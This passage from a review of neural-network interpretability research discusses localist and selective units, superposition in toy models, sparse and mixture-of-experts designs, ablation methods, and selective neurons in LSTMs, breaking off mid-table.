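Localist units can also appear in networks that never hold two things at once. Bowers describes a network without memory that learned to name people from photographs shown one at a time. Of its 500 hidden units, 16 responded selectively to one person's face. Similar networks trained to map random binary patterns to other random patterns had only distributed codes. The tasks differed in at least two ways, because the photographs had continuous values and several photographs shared the same output. Bowers did not know whether the images or the shared outputs led to the selective units.

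Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) give a partial answer in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, because they used artificial binary inputs, many of which shared an output. Each input had 500 bits and belonged to one of ten classes. Each class had its own block of 50 bits that were always 1 in its members, and the other 450 bits were random. (In a 12-bit version with three classes, every member of the first class would start with 1111, followed by eight random bits.) The standard data set had 50 members per class. A network with one hidden layer learned to output a fixed 50-bit pattern for each class, 25 of them ones.

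The researchers trained at least ten networks for each condition, and all reached 100 per cent accuracy. Between 0 and 10 per cent of the hidden units passed the strict localist test. The probability of one unit passing for a given class by chance is about 4 in 10⁷¹. Localist units can therefore form without continuous inputs and without the network having to hold several things at once.

The shared block of ones was necessary, though. When the researchers switched random bits in the block to zero, the number of localist units fell, reaching zero when about 40 per cent of the bits were off. A simple unit that adds up the 50 bits of its class's block shows why this might happen. If a third of the random bits are ones, the unit's total is 50 for every member of the class and about 17 for a typical non-member, and the highest total among the 450 non-members is about 27. With 40 per cent of the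 block switched off, the total for members is only about 30, so the gap almost closes. A strict count of localist units therefore depends partly on whether the data contain a feature that cleanly separates a class from the rest. Photographs rarely contain such a feature, which may be one reason researchers found no localist units in AlexNet.

Another reason AlexNet lacked localist units may be its one-hot outputs. Gale and colleagues at first avoided one-hot outputs because they worried that a localist output layer would induce localist hidden units, but when they tried such outputs, far fewer hidden units were localist. They suggest that a network benefits from a few localist units and does not need to learn more if the output layer already provides them. They concluded that localist units are very unlikely in the layer just before a one-hot output. AlexNet fits this conclusion, but researchers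 also found none in the earlier layers they tested, where Gale and colleagues thought localist units were more likely.

They also tested dropout, a common technique that switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step. The table shows the number of localist units in 220 to 310 networks at each dropout level.

| Share of units switched off | 0% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
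| Mean number of localist units | 18.4 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 34.5 | 73.8 |
| Lowest and highest | 8–34 | 4–29 | 7–41 | 15–57 | 0–125 |

Dropout makes a large difference to the mean number of localist units only at levels that engineers seldom use. In the usual range of 20 to 50 per cent, the mean hardly changes, and at 20 per cent it is slightly lower than without dropout.

Gale and colleagues think that localist units protect a network against this kind of noise. With 20 per cent dropout, a fully distributed code loses a fifth of its information at every training step, while a single localist unit is intact 80 per cent of the time. Spare copies of the unit make the localist code safer. This argument is weaker for 90 per cent dropout, where the effect is largest. With 74 localist units for ten classes, each class has about seven copies, and all seven are off in 0.9⁷ ≈ 48 per cent of the training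 steps, so the network must also be relying on other units.

### Noise that makes a code sparse

In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained networks to reconstruct small photographs from copies with random noise added. The noise made the hidden layer sparse, with fewer units active for each image, although the training did not reward sparseness directly.

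The cause is the function *f*, which replaces negative sums with zero and is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Suppose the noise in a unit's sum has a standard deviation of 1. If the sum without noise is 0, the unit should output 0, but its average output is 0.40, because the ReLU removes the negative half of the noise and keeps the positive half. If the sum without noise is −3, the average output is only 0.0004. A unit therefore passes on the least noise if its sum is far below zero for most inputs. When it has to be active, its sum should be well above zero so that noise cannot switch it off. The units in the trained networks behaved roughly like this, and many specialised in simple patterns such as edges.

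Bricken and colleagues found that training with noise did little or no harm to performance in most networks. In a small language model, noise during the first part of training cut the share of active units in three layers from 17, 18 and 30 per cent to 6, 2 and 13 per cent, with no significant loss of performance. AlexNet's accuracy on new images, however, fell from 82 to about 62 per cent, and the network looked sparse only because many units had stopped responding to anything.

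They did not test for localist units, and a sparse code need not contain any. Their explanation probably doesn't apply to the dropout results either, because Gale and colleagues used sigmoids (smooth S-shaped functions between 0 and 1) in their dropout experiments, and the effect disappeared when the ReLU was replaced with a sigmoid.

### Two features and one unit

The opposite question is when training makes a unit serve more than one feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in very small networks with artificial features, so that they knew exactly what there was to represent. A network receives a list of feature values *x*, squeezes it into a smaller number of hidden units *h*, and tries to reconstruct the list:

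*h* = *Wx*,

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

*W* is a table of weights, *W*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and *b* is a list of constants. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with each feature's squared difference multiplied by a number for that feature's importance.

When most features were present most of the time, the networks stored the most important ones separately and dropped the rest, but they used superposition when features were rare. In one of Elhage and colleagues' networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, the features often formed pairs that shared a direction but had opposite signs.

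The smallest case has two equally important features and one hidden unit. Suppose each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other. A feature is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 when present, and its value is 0 when absent.

The network can reserve the unit for the first feature, with weights (1, 0). It then reconstructs that feature perfectly and knows nothing about the second. The best it can do for the second is to output its average value, *p*/2, every time. The expected squared error is the variance of the second feature:

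reserved unit: *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

Or the two features can share the unit, with weights (1, −1), so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. The first output is ReLU(*h*) and the second is ReLU(−*h*). If only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.8, then *h* = 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is exactly right. If the second feature is also present, with a value of 0.5, then *h* = 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0. Each output is wrong by 0.5, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random values is 1/6 on average, so the two errors add up to 1/3. They occur only when both features are present, which has probability *p*²:

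shared unit: *p*²/3.

Sharing is better when *p*²/3 < *p*/3 − *p*²/4, which simplifies to *p* < 4/7.

| Probability that a feature is present | Error with reserved unit | Error with shared unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained also switched abruptly between reserving and sharing, as their calculations had predicted. This switch requires the ReLU in the output. Without it, a first feature of 0.8 would make the second output −0.8 instead of 0, and sharing would never be worthwhile.

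### One word, two problems

Both literatures on "superposition" describe the same interference between things that are present together, although Bowers and colleagues report that superposition produces localist units and Elhage and colleagues report that it produces polysemantic ones. Suppose two features share a unit, and the second subtracts from the first. An activation of 0.3 could then mean that the first feature is present alone with a value of 0.3, or that both are present with values of 0.8 and 0.5. This is a superposition catastrophe in a single unit. The more often the features occur together, the more errors sharing causes, and the greater the advantage of representing them separately.

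The memory experiments partly fit this pattern. Localist units appeared only in networks that had learned lists, and a given opening consonant appears in about 61 per cent of nine-word lists but only about 10 per cent of single words. But the two vocabularies produced equally crowded lists, and only the larger one led to localist units. With the smaller vocabulary, a network has the advantage of being able to guess which combinations are likely, which the toy calculation leaves out.

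The two settings also differ in whether the network has enough hidden units. A toy network shares units because it has too few. Bowers and colleagues' networks had 200 hidden units for 30 letters, enough for each letter to have its own. When trained on one word at a time, they still learned distributed codes, so a shortage of units cannot be the reason.

Keeping features apart is also only an option if there is somewhere to put them. Suppose the two features in the toy example tend to occur together, with a probability *q* of both being present that is greater than *p*². The network can then give both features the same positive weight, 1/√2, and output half their sum for each. The expected error is

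*p*/3 − *q*/4,

which is always smaller than the error with a reserved unit. So if a network has only one unit for two features that tend to occur together, the best solution is never to reserve it for one of them. It is to store either their difference or their average, depending on how often they coincide. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks did collapse correlated features into an average when space was short. When there was enough space, the networks stored correlated features in separate directions that did not interfere.

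### Units that are mixed by chance

A network can represent features in separate directions without giving each feature its own unit, as the earlier example of two features spread over two units showed. If two hidden units are linear, the network can rotate the directions of two features by any angle and undo the rotation with its outgoing weights, without making any errors. Training starts from random weights and does not favor any angle, so the angle is left to chance and both units will almost always respond to both features. The units are then polysemantic even though there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

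A linear hidden layer has no privileged basis, in Elhage and colleagues' terms, which means that the directions of single units are no more special than any others. Adding a ReLU or a similar function gives the layer a privileged basis, because the function acts on each unit separately, so rotating the activations changes the result. This makes features more likely to line up with units but doesn't guarantee that they will.

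Elhage and colleagues showed what a privileged basis can do in a network that had to output the absolute value of each input. One way to compute this is

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*),

which takes two hidden units per feature. A network with 40 hidden units can therefore handle 20 features in this way, but they gave it 100. When features were common, each hidden unit represented a single feature. As features became rarer, more and more units were polysemantic, though the units for the most important features tended to remain monosemantic. Many of the others had one main feature with a large weight and further features with small ones. Such a unit looks monosemantic if one examines only the inputs that activate it most.

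Sigmoids also act on each unit separately, so the hidden layers in the word experiments had a privileged basis too. The networks that learned one word at a time still had distributed codes, probably because many arrangements of the hidden layer solved this easy task equally well, very few of them were localist, and the random starting weights determined which one training found. A layer may also be polysemantic because it doesn't represent features as directions, a possibility that *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists separately from a shortage of units.

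### Networks designed for readable units

If shortage and chance both produce polysemantic units, a designer can try to counteract both. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition in the toy networks by penalizing the total activity of the hidden units. The networks then represented fewer features, so their reconstructions were worse.

They also pointed out that the number of units may be the wrong thing to limit. An ordinary network computes every unit for every input, even though many turn out to be zero. If a network had to compute only the active units, a designer could split a polysemantic unit into one unit per feature without adding computation. A mixture-of-experts model partly achieves this by dividing each feed-forward block into many smaller networks, called experts, and using a component called the router to pick a few of them for each piece of text. Elhage and colleagues therefore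 expected such models to have less superposition.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee tested this in 12 language models in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026). They chose 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, and collected equal numbers of examples with and without each. They then trained simple classifiers limited to 1, 2, 4 or up to 64 neurons. If a single neuron is enough to recognise a concept, the concept does not have to be spread over many.

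One neuron was often almost as good as 64 in the mixture-of-experts models, but usually not in ordinary models. A model that uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time did better than an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Models that use a smaller share of their experts also did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent of its experts, outperformed Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter.

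However, the comparison favours the mixture-of-experts models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues picked the best layer in each ordinary model but the best expert in any layer of each mixture-of-experts model, so the mixture-of-experts models had more candidates. They also tested each expert only on text that the router had sent to it, and this routing had already excluded many possible false alarms.

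Because the sample contains equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the F1 score also doesn't reveal the problem of rare classes that affected the butterfly unit. A neuron that responds to 95 per cent of the examples of a concept and 5 per cent of everything else has an F1 of 0.95 in a balanced sample. If the concept occurs in one word in a thousand, the same neuron's F1 in ordinary text is below 0.04, because nearly all its responses are to something else. The experiment is good evidence that these models need fewer neurons to signal a concept, but weaker evidence that those neurons signal only that concept.

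Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) hold in *Sparse Transformer* that the active units of mixture-of-experts models remain polysemantic. They also doubt softmax linear units, an activation function that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to reduce the average activity of neurons. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that lower activity can hide a neuron's extra meanings without removing them. Gao and colleagues proposed a third approach in 2025, the weight-sparse transformer, which limits the connections between units instead of their activity so that researchers can trace small circuits.

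The Sparse Transformer, a small five-layer language model trained on a collection of simple children's stories called TinyStories, sets a hard limit on how many neurons can be active. In the main version, each feed-forward block has 8,192 neurons, and for each piece of text the model keeps only the eight most active and sets the rest to zero.

Korznikov and colleagues tested 100 random neurons from each model. A larger language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote a description of each neuron based on the texts that activated it most. It then used only that description to predict which of 20 new texts would activate the neuron. Ten of the 20 did.

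| Model | Neurons per block | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse Transformer, 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 86.6% |
| Ordinary, same number of neurons | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Ordinary, same quality of prediction | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Ordinary, smallest | 256 | 56.5% |
| Guessing | – | 50% |

The second row shows that having more neurons explains only a small part of the difference. The third row shows that the Sparse Transformer needs eight times as many neurons per block to predict text as well as an ordinary model. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise a lower figure. They trained 35 models of different widths and found that a model with eight active neurons needs only about 2.3 times as many neurons to predict text as well as one with 64 active. But that compares one sparse model with another. The Sparse Transformer also has to calculate the activity of all 8,192 neurons before it can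 pick the top eight, although Korznikov and colleagues hope that designs like mixture-of-experts could avoid most of this work.

They then did the reverse, training an ordinary block of 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse block of 8,192 fairly readable ones. Each neuron in the smaller block drew 80 per cent of its associations from about 150 of the original neurons. One combined parts of the body, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. This is what one would expect if neurons become polysemantic because a network has too few of them.

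Korznikov and colleagues also report that sparse neurons that were often active together had similar patterns of activity in the smaller block. This doesn't show that frequent co-activation leads to sharing rather than separation, because they measured each pattern by averaging the smaller block's activity over the texts that activated the sparse neuron. Two neurons that are always active together are activated by the same texts, so their averages are the same even if the smaller block keeps their signals completely separate.

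## Does a network depend on its selective units?

Researchers usually test whether a network depends on a unit by ablating it. They hold the unit's activity at one fixed value, so that it carries no information about the input, and test the network again without retraining it. If accuracy falls, the network was relying on the unit in some way, but unchanged accuracy is harder to interpret.

### Three identical detectors

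Suppose three units each have an activity of 1 when a picture shows a lighthouse and 0 otherwise. The network outputs "lighthouse" if their activities add up to at least 1.

| Detectors removed | Sum for a lighthouse | Does the network recognise it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | Yes |
| Any one | 2 | Yes |
| Any two | 1 | Yes |
| All three | 0 | No |

Suppose a network has three lighthouse detectors, any one of which is enough for it to recognise lighthouses. A researcher who removes one detector at a time will find no effect and may conclude that the network doesn't use them, even though it can't recognise any lighthouse once all three are gone. Removing a fourth unit that responds to lighthouses but has outgoing weights of zero also has no effect. The researcher can distinguish this unit from the detectors only by removing units in combination. Once two detectors are gone, removing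 the third ruins recognition, but removing the fourth unit never has an effect.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and about 22 million triples. Researchers can instead look for duplicates in the recordings. *Frivolous Units* (2019) separately measures how many of the network's answers survive the removal of random units from a layer, and how many units the layer could spare while keeping 95 per cent of the variation in its activity. The second measurement would show that the lighthouse detectors are copies of each other. It would also count the fourth unit as a copy, so only the weights or a combined ablation can show which copies the network uses.

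### Which value means "off"?

Most experimenters set the unit to zero. But, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the network. A unit's activity for input *x* is the sum of its average *μ* and a departure from that average:

*a*(*x*) = *μ* + *δ*(*x*).

Zero ablation removes both the unit's average activity and its deviation from that average, *δ*(*x*), while mean ablation, which sets the unit to its average, removes only *δ*(*x*), as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains. Suppose a unit's activity always lies between 9 and 11. Later layers may depend on receiving about 10 from it, so zero ablation could do great damage even if the unit carries almost no information about the input.

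For selective units, mean ablation is often more disruptive than zero ablation. The Monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet is at zero for most images but has an average activity of about 1.7. Zero ablation changes nothing for those images, whereas mean ablation gives each of them a weak butterfly signal. This may be why mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in the image networks that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They used zero ablation in all their main experiments.

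A third method, resample ablation, replaces the unit's activity with its activity on another input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) considers this probably the most principled choice, because every substituted value occurs naturally.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat all these methods as different doses of one intervention. They worked with language models that judged statements true or false, and paired each statement with a near-identical one of the opposite kind. If a neuron has activity *a* for a statement and *a*′ for its partner, setting it to *v* gives a dose of

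*λ* = (2*v* − *a* − *a*′) / (*a* − *a*′).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activity unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value for the partner statement. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 4 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner. Setting the activity to zero is a dose of −1.67 for the true statement, which makes the neuron signal "false" more strongly than it normally does for the false statement. For the false statement, the dose is +1.67, which exaggerates the signal the experimenter meant to remove.

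Ahmad and colleagues describe another reason why an ablation may have a small effect. They examined 81 later units and directions that the main truth-signalling neurons could influence, and found that 52 of them opposed the signal in the intact model. If a neuron adds 5 to the score for "true" and a later one responds by subtracting 2, removing the first lowers the score by only 3. On this account, the opposition disappears after an ablation because the signal that caused it is gone, not because the model is repairing itself, as earlier researchers had thought.

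### Fragile networks and selective units

Morcos and colleagues began by studying generalisation, a network's ability to handle inputs outside its training set. They used a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. For some versions, they shuffled part or all of the training labels. A network can learn shuffled labels only by memorising the images one by one.

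They then removed more and more units in random order and found that accuracy on the training set fell faster in networks that had memorised shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues had expected this, because memorising should use more of a network's capacity, which makes a randomly chosen unit more likely to be one the network needs.

The pattern also held when the labels were correct. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across another 192 networks trained with various settings, the correlation between robustness to ablation and accuracy on new images was 0.914.

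Networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy as units were removed, until the share removed reached the share that dropout had switched off during training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than the others. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network can become robust to dropout by making only as many copies of each signal as dropout requires.

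Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more than others. They gave each unit a class selectivity score (the CCMAS formula) and measured how much the network's error on new images rose when they removed it. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and the rise in error was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less, mainly because of a strong relationship in the early layers. In the ImageNet network, selective channels were no more important than others.

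They concluded that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that methods that study such units may be misleading. CCMAS is a poor measure of how well a unit detects a class, but the results were similar when they used mutual information, which is also high for units that carry information about several classes.

A more serious limit, which they acknowledge, is that they tested selectivity for classes, not features. A curve detector, for example, counts as unselective, so if removing it does a lot of damage, the result would appear to show that unselective units matter. Early layers consist largely of detectors for such simple patterns, which may explain part of the negative correlation there.

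### One class in 365

Zhou, whose group had reported object detectors in 2015, replied within months with Sun and other colleagues in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They removed units from AlexNet and a ResNet-18 one at a time and measured accuracy separately for every class.

One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points for the class "waterfall" and also reduced it for "fountain" and "hot spring". For more than half the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points.

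The largest of 365 changes will usually look impressive, even if all of them are due to chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random directions in place of units, and the largest drops were smaller. Their result is also more credible because the classes most affected fit what the units appear to respond to.

They confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that removing more selective units does less damage to overall accuracy. But they also found that the damage to the worst-affected class increased with the selectivity of the removed unit.

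| Effect of removal, in percentage points | Narrow unit | Broad unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss for the class that suffers most | 50 | 1 |
| Loss for every other class | 0 | 1 |
| Overall loss with 365 classes | 0.14 | 1 |
| Overall loss with 10 classes | 5 | 1 |

In a network with 365 classes, removing a narrowly selective unit can barely change overall accuracy yet greatly reduce accuracy on the worst-hit class. Morcos and colleagues tested how much the network as a whole depends on a unit, while Zhou and colleagues tested whether any class depends on it. The per-class test is fairer for a supposed detector, because a unit that detects one kind of thing should matter only for classes where that thing matters.

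This doesn't account for everything Morcos and colleagues found. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so removing a unit essential to one of them would have had a large effect on overall accuracy. The selective channels in that network were probably either dispensable or duplicated.

A unit's selectivity also only partly predicts which class depends on it most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for all 365 classes, which class's accuracy would fall most if the unit were removed. On units from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 38 per cent of the time, far better than guessing.

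### Training a network to be less selective

An ablation shows what happens when a network loses a unit it was trained with. It cannot show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term for selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − *α* × average class selectivity.

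A negative *α* penalises selectivity and a positive *α* rewards it. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training | *α* | Average selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| Mild penalty | −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| Stronger penalty | −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from ordinary |
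| Strong reward | 5 | – | about 25% |

A selectivity score of 0.35 means that a unit responds about twice as strongly to its favourite class as to the rest, and 0.12 means 1.3 times as strongly. Penalties that pushed average selectivity below about 0.10 reduced accuracy. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2 per cent. Even the smallest reward for selectivity reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet.

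The penalty might have shifted selectivity from single units to directions (weighted sums of units) instead of reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the direction with the highest class selectivity. The penalty lowered this maximum too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Those layers still had highly selective directions even though their units had become less selective.

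These results show that networks can classify images well with much less class selectivity in their units than they usually learn. They do not rule out that an ordinary network depends on its selective units, because a network trained with a penalty on selectivity learns a different solution. Removing the bed unit, for example, harms the network that has it, although another network might recognise bedrooms without such a unit.

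In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks learn selectivity that they could do without. They followed ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle parts of the network but stayed high in the last part.

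In the early and middle parts of the network, removing the most selective channels generally did more damage in the first epochs than later, but even then it did less damage than removing random channels. In the last part, removing the most selective channels did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

Ranadive and colleagues also applied a much stronger penalty on selectivity (*α* = −20) to the early and middle parts. The network never reached normal accuracy if the penalty applied from the start, but accuracy was almost normal if it began after the first epoch or later. They suggest that a new network behaves almost like a linear one, so its later layers can use crude class signals from the earlier layers as a shortcut. The selective units that remain in those earlier layers at the end of training would then be left over from this stage.

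The timing fits this account, but a simpler explanation is that any strong penalty may disturb a network that has not yet learned anything. When the researchers lifted the penalty after the first few epochs, the networks recovered, but this took more than 20 epochs, so early selectivity seems helpful for training but not essential.

If the account is right, some selective units are like the lamp in Thomas and French's serving machine, which tracks the decision without influencing it. Unlike the lamp, these units would have helped earlier in training. Their selectivity would be left over from learning, and a researcher who examined only the finished network could easily conclude, wrongly, that it still serves a function.

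### Snow, trees and doors

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended the class-by-class test to groups of units. In a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of place, they ranked the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one harmed recognition of a given class. They ranked the channels on training images and ran the final tests on other images, so that chance effects in the ranking would not inflate the results.

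The four most important channels for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The ski resort figures below come from a balanced test, in which guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Channels left in the layer | Ski resort against other places | All 365 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | – |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

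A balanced score is the average of the share of ski resorts recognised and the share of other places correctly rejected. If the network almost never mistakes another place for a ski resort, the fall from 81.4 to 53.5 means that it recognises about 7 per cent of ski resorts instead of 63, a loss of 56 points. The overall loss of 0.7 points adds up to about 256 points over the 365 classes, so the other classes together must have lost about 200.

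This would be expected if the channels detect features that many places share, such as snow and trees. Across the layer, the channels that best matched a human concept were those that mattered to many classes. But Bau and colleagues chose the channels for their importance before looking at what those channels respond to. The ski resort experiment therefore shows that each class depends on a few channels, but not that a selective channel is likely to be important.

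They also studied a network trained to generate pictures of churches, and chose the 20 channels whose activity best matched the position of trees in the finished pictures. Switching these off removed 53.3 per cent of the tree pixels over 10,000 pictures and left the buildings intact. Where a tree had hidden part of a building, the network filled in walls and windows. Here selectivity did predict what the channels do, but nearly half the tree pixels remained, so other channels must also produce trees.

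Bau and colleagues also set 20 "door" channels to a high level at chosen positions. Doors readily appeared on buildings, especially where there had been a window, and their size and style suited the building. The same intervention almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree, so a unit's effect depends on activity in the rest of the network.

(In a generator the word "detector" doesn't really fit, because the channels are active before the picture exists. They help to cause the tree instead of responding to it.)

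### Newer tests in image networks

Several recent studies support the finding that particular classes depend on particular units. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a ResNet-50 unit that responds to cats' eyes. Removing it mainly reduces accuracy for kinds of cat. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) chose groups of ResNet-50 channels by their contribution to the output and tested them for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With only the channels for one class kept, the network could accurately classify only that class. This resembles Bau and colleagues' result, in which keeping 20 channels preserved the network's ability to recognize ski resorts.

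*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that removing a selected set of connected units from a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, reduced accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random units reduced it by 0.81 points. Random units are a weak comparison because many of them may be nearly inactive for the images used. A stronger test would compare the selected units with others whose removal changes the layer's output by the same amount.

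*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) tests the effects of suppressing and activating selective units in a model whose units are arranged on a sheet, with similar units close together. Suppressing the most face-selective 10 per cent of units impaired face recognition, while suppressing the regions for bodies, scenes or objects left it almost intact. When the researchers drove 15 per cent of the face-selective units towards "face", the model's output was "face" for nearly every picture.

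The clearest recent case against relying on selectivity comes from satellite radar. Radar images contain speckle, a grainy noise that makes the scene harder to see. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied a model that reconstructs hidden parts of such images. They used artificial scenes for which they knew the right answer. Speckle made the reconstructions worse. Singh and Krishna then gave chosen neurons the activity they would have had without speckle, and measured how much of the lost quality returned.

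| Neurons restored to their speckle-free values | Share of the loss recovered |
| --- | --- |
| 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle | −2.5% |
| 64 neurons in the first block, chosen by estimated effect on the reconstruction | 44.1% |
| 64 in that block whose activity speckle changes most | 29.1% |
| 64 random neurons in that block | 0.2% to 5.1% |

The 64 effective neurons carry information about the scene itself. When Singh and Krishna gave them speckle-free activity from a different scene, adjusted to make an equally large change, the reconstruction was worse than with no intervention. When they restored the 64 but kept the speckle-selective neurons at their noisy values, 96.5 per cent of the improvement remained.

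Changing the neurons that respond most to the noise is therefore a poor way to repair its effects, but the model may still use them. If they work as speckle detectors and later layers use their output to compensate for the noise, setting them to "no speckle" while the image is still speckled would give those layers false information. The reconstruction should then get slightly worse, as it did. Testing whether the model uses the signal would require changing it separately from the noise, for example by switching these neurons on for a clean image.

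### Telling use from correlation

Ablating the bed unit harms the recognition of bedrooms, but this result alone doesn't show that the unit signals beds. It may respond to pillows, curtains or lamps, which bedrooms also contain. If it does signal beds and the network uses that signal, several other predictions should also hold.

| Intervention | Prediction |
| --- | --- |
| Erase only the bed from a photograph | The unit's activity drops |
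| Remove the unit together with any duplicates | The network fails on bedrooms where the bed is visible, and much less on those where it is out of view |
| Give the unit its activity from another photograph | The effect depends on whether that photograph shows a bed |
| Raise the unit's activity for an empty room | The network leans towards "bedroom" or "youth hostel" |

Removing an object from an image tests whether a unit responds to that object. *LINE* (2026) used an image generator to remove a volcano or a steam train from a photograph while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged, and the activity of the corresponding units in a ResNet-50 fell almost to zero. This is good evidence that the objects caused the units' activity, but it doesn't show that anything later in the network depends on that activity.

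The other three interventions test whether the network uses the unit. Comparing photographs with and without a visible bed is especially informative because both groups belong to the same class, so a unit that merely tracks the class "bedroom" should matter equally for both. Raising a unit's activity is useful when duplicate units hide the effect of removing it, but a negative result is hard to interpret, since even Bau and colleagues' door channels had no effect when activated in the sky. An experimenter should also keep the unit's activity within its natural range, because an extreme value may push the network towards an answer that the unit never supports in ordinary use.

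## What do single neurons in language models detect?

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, so its training has no classes like "Monarch butterfly" that researchers could match with its units. They first have to work out which property of the text a unit responds to. Researchers began with recurrent networks, which read a text one character or word at a time. Transformers have since replaced them in most language models, but recurrent networks still provide some of the clearest cases of a model that relies on a single unit.

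### Quotation marks, brackets and indentation

The networks were of a type called LSTM (long short-term memory), in which each hidden unit, or cell, stores a value. At each step the network updates it:

new value = *F* × old value + *I* × candidate value.

The candidate depends on the current input and on the network's previous activity. The forget gate *F* and the input gate *I* lie between 0 and 1, and the network recalculates them at every step. The cell keeps its old value whatever the input is if *F* = 1 and *I* = 0, and the candidate replaces that value if *F* = 0 and *I* = 1.

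Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. One cell switched on inside quotation marks. Others switched on inside comments or inside the brackets after an "if", and one became more active as the code was indented further. Another tracked position within a line, with activation that started high and fell with each character until the line ended.

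Training could only link events up to 100 characters apart, but the quotation cell kept track of a quotation of about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on short passages and then generalise to longer ones. They chose cells that were easy to interpret, and they displayed the cells' activity on sample texts. This is good evidence that such cells exist, but it does not show how common they are or whether the network depends on them.

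### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a simple classifier to tell positive from negative reviews using the units' values at the end of each review. A threshold on just one unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units. They concluded that this unit's value contains almost all the information the model retains about sentiment.

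They also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the model generated reviews. At +1, it produced praise for a hammock and a pair of trousers. At −1, it produced complaints, although some of these reviews also contained a positive sentence. The rest of the network therefore uses the unit's signal.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) disputed the claim that the unit holds nearly all the information. They trained classifiers with and without the unit on four sets of reviews. The table covers two of these sets, SST (single sentences from film reviews) and IMDB (full-length reviews).

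| Units available to the classifier | SST | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- |
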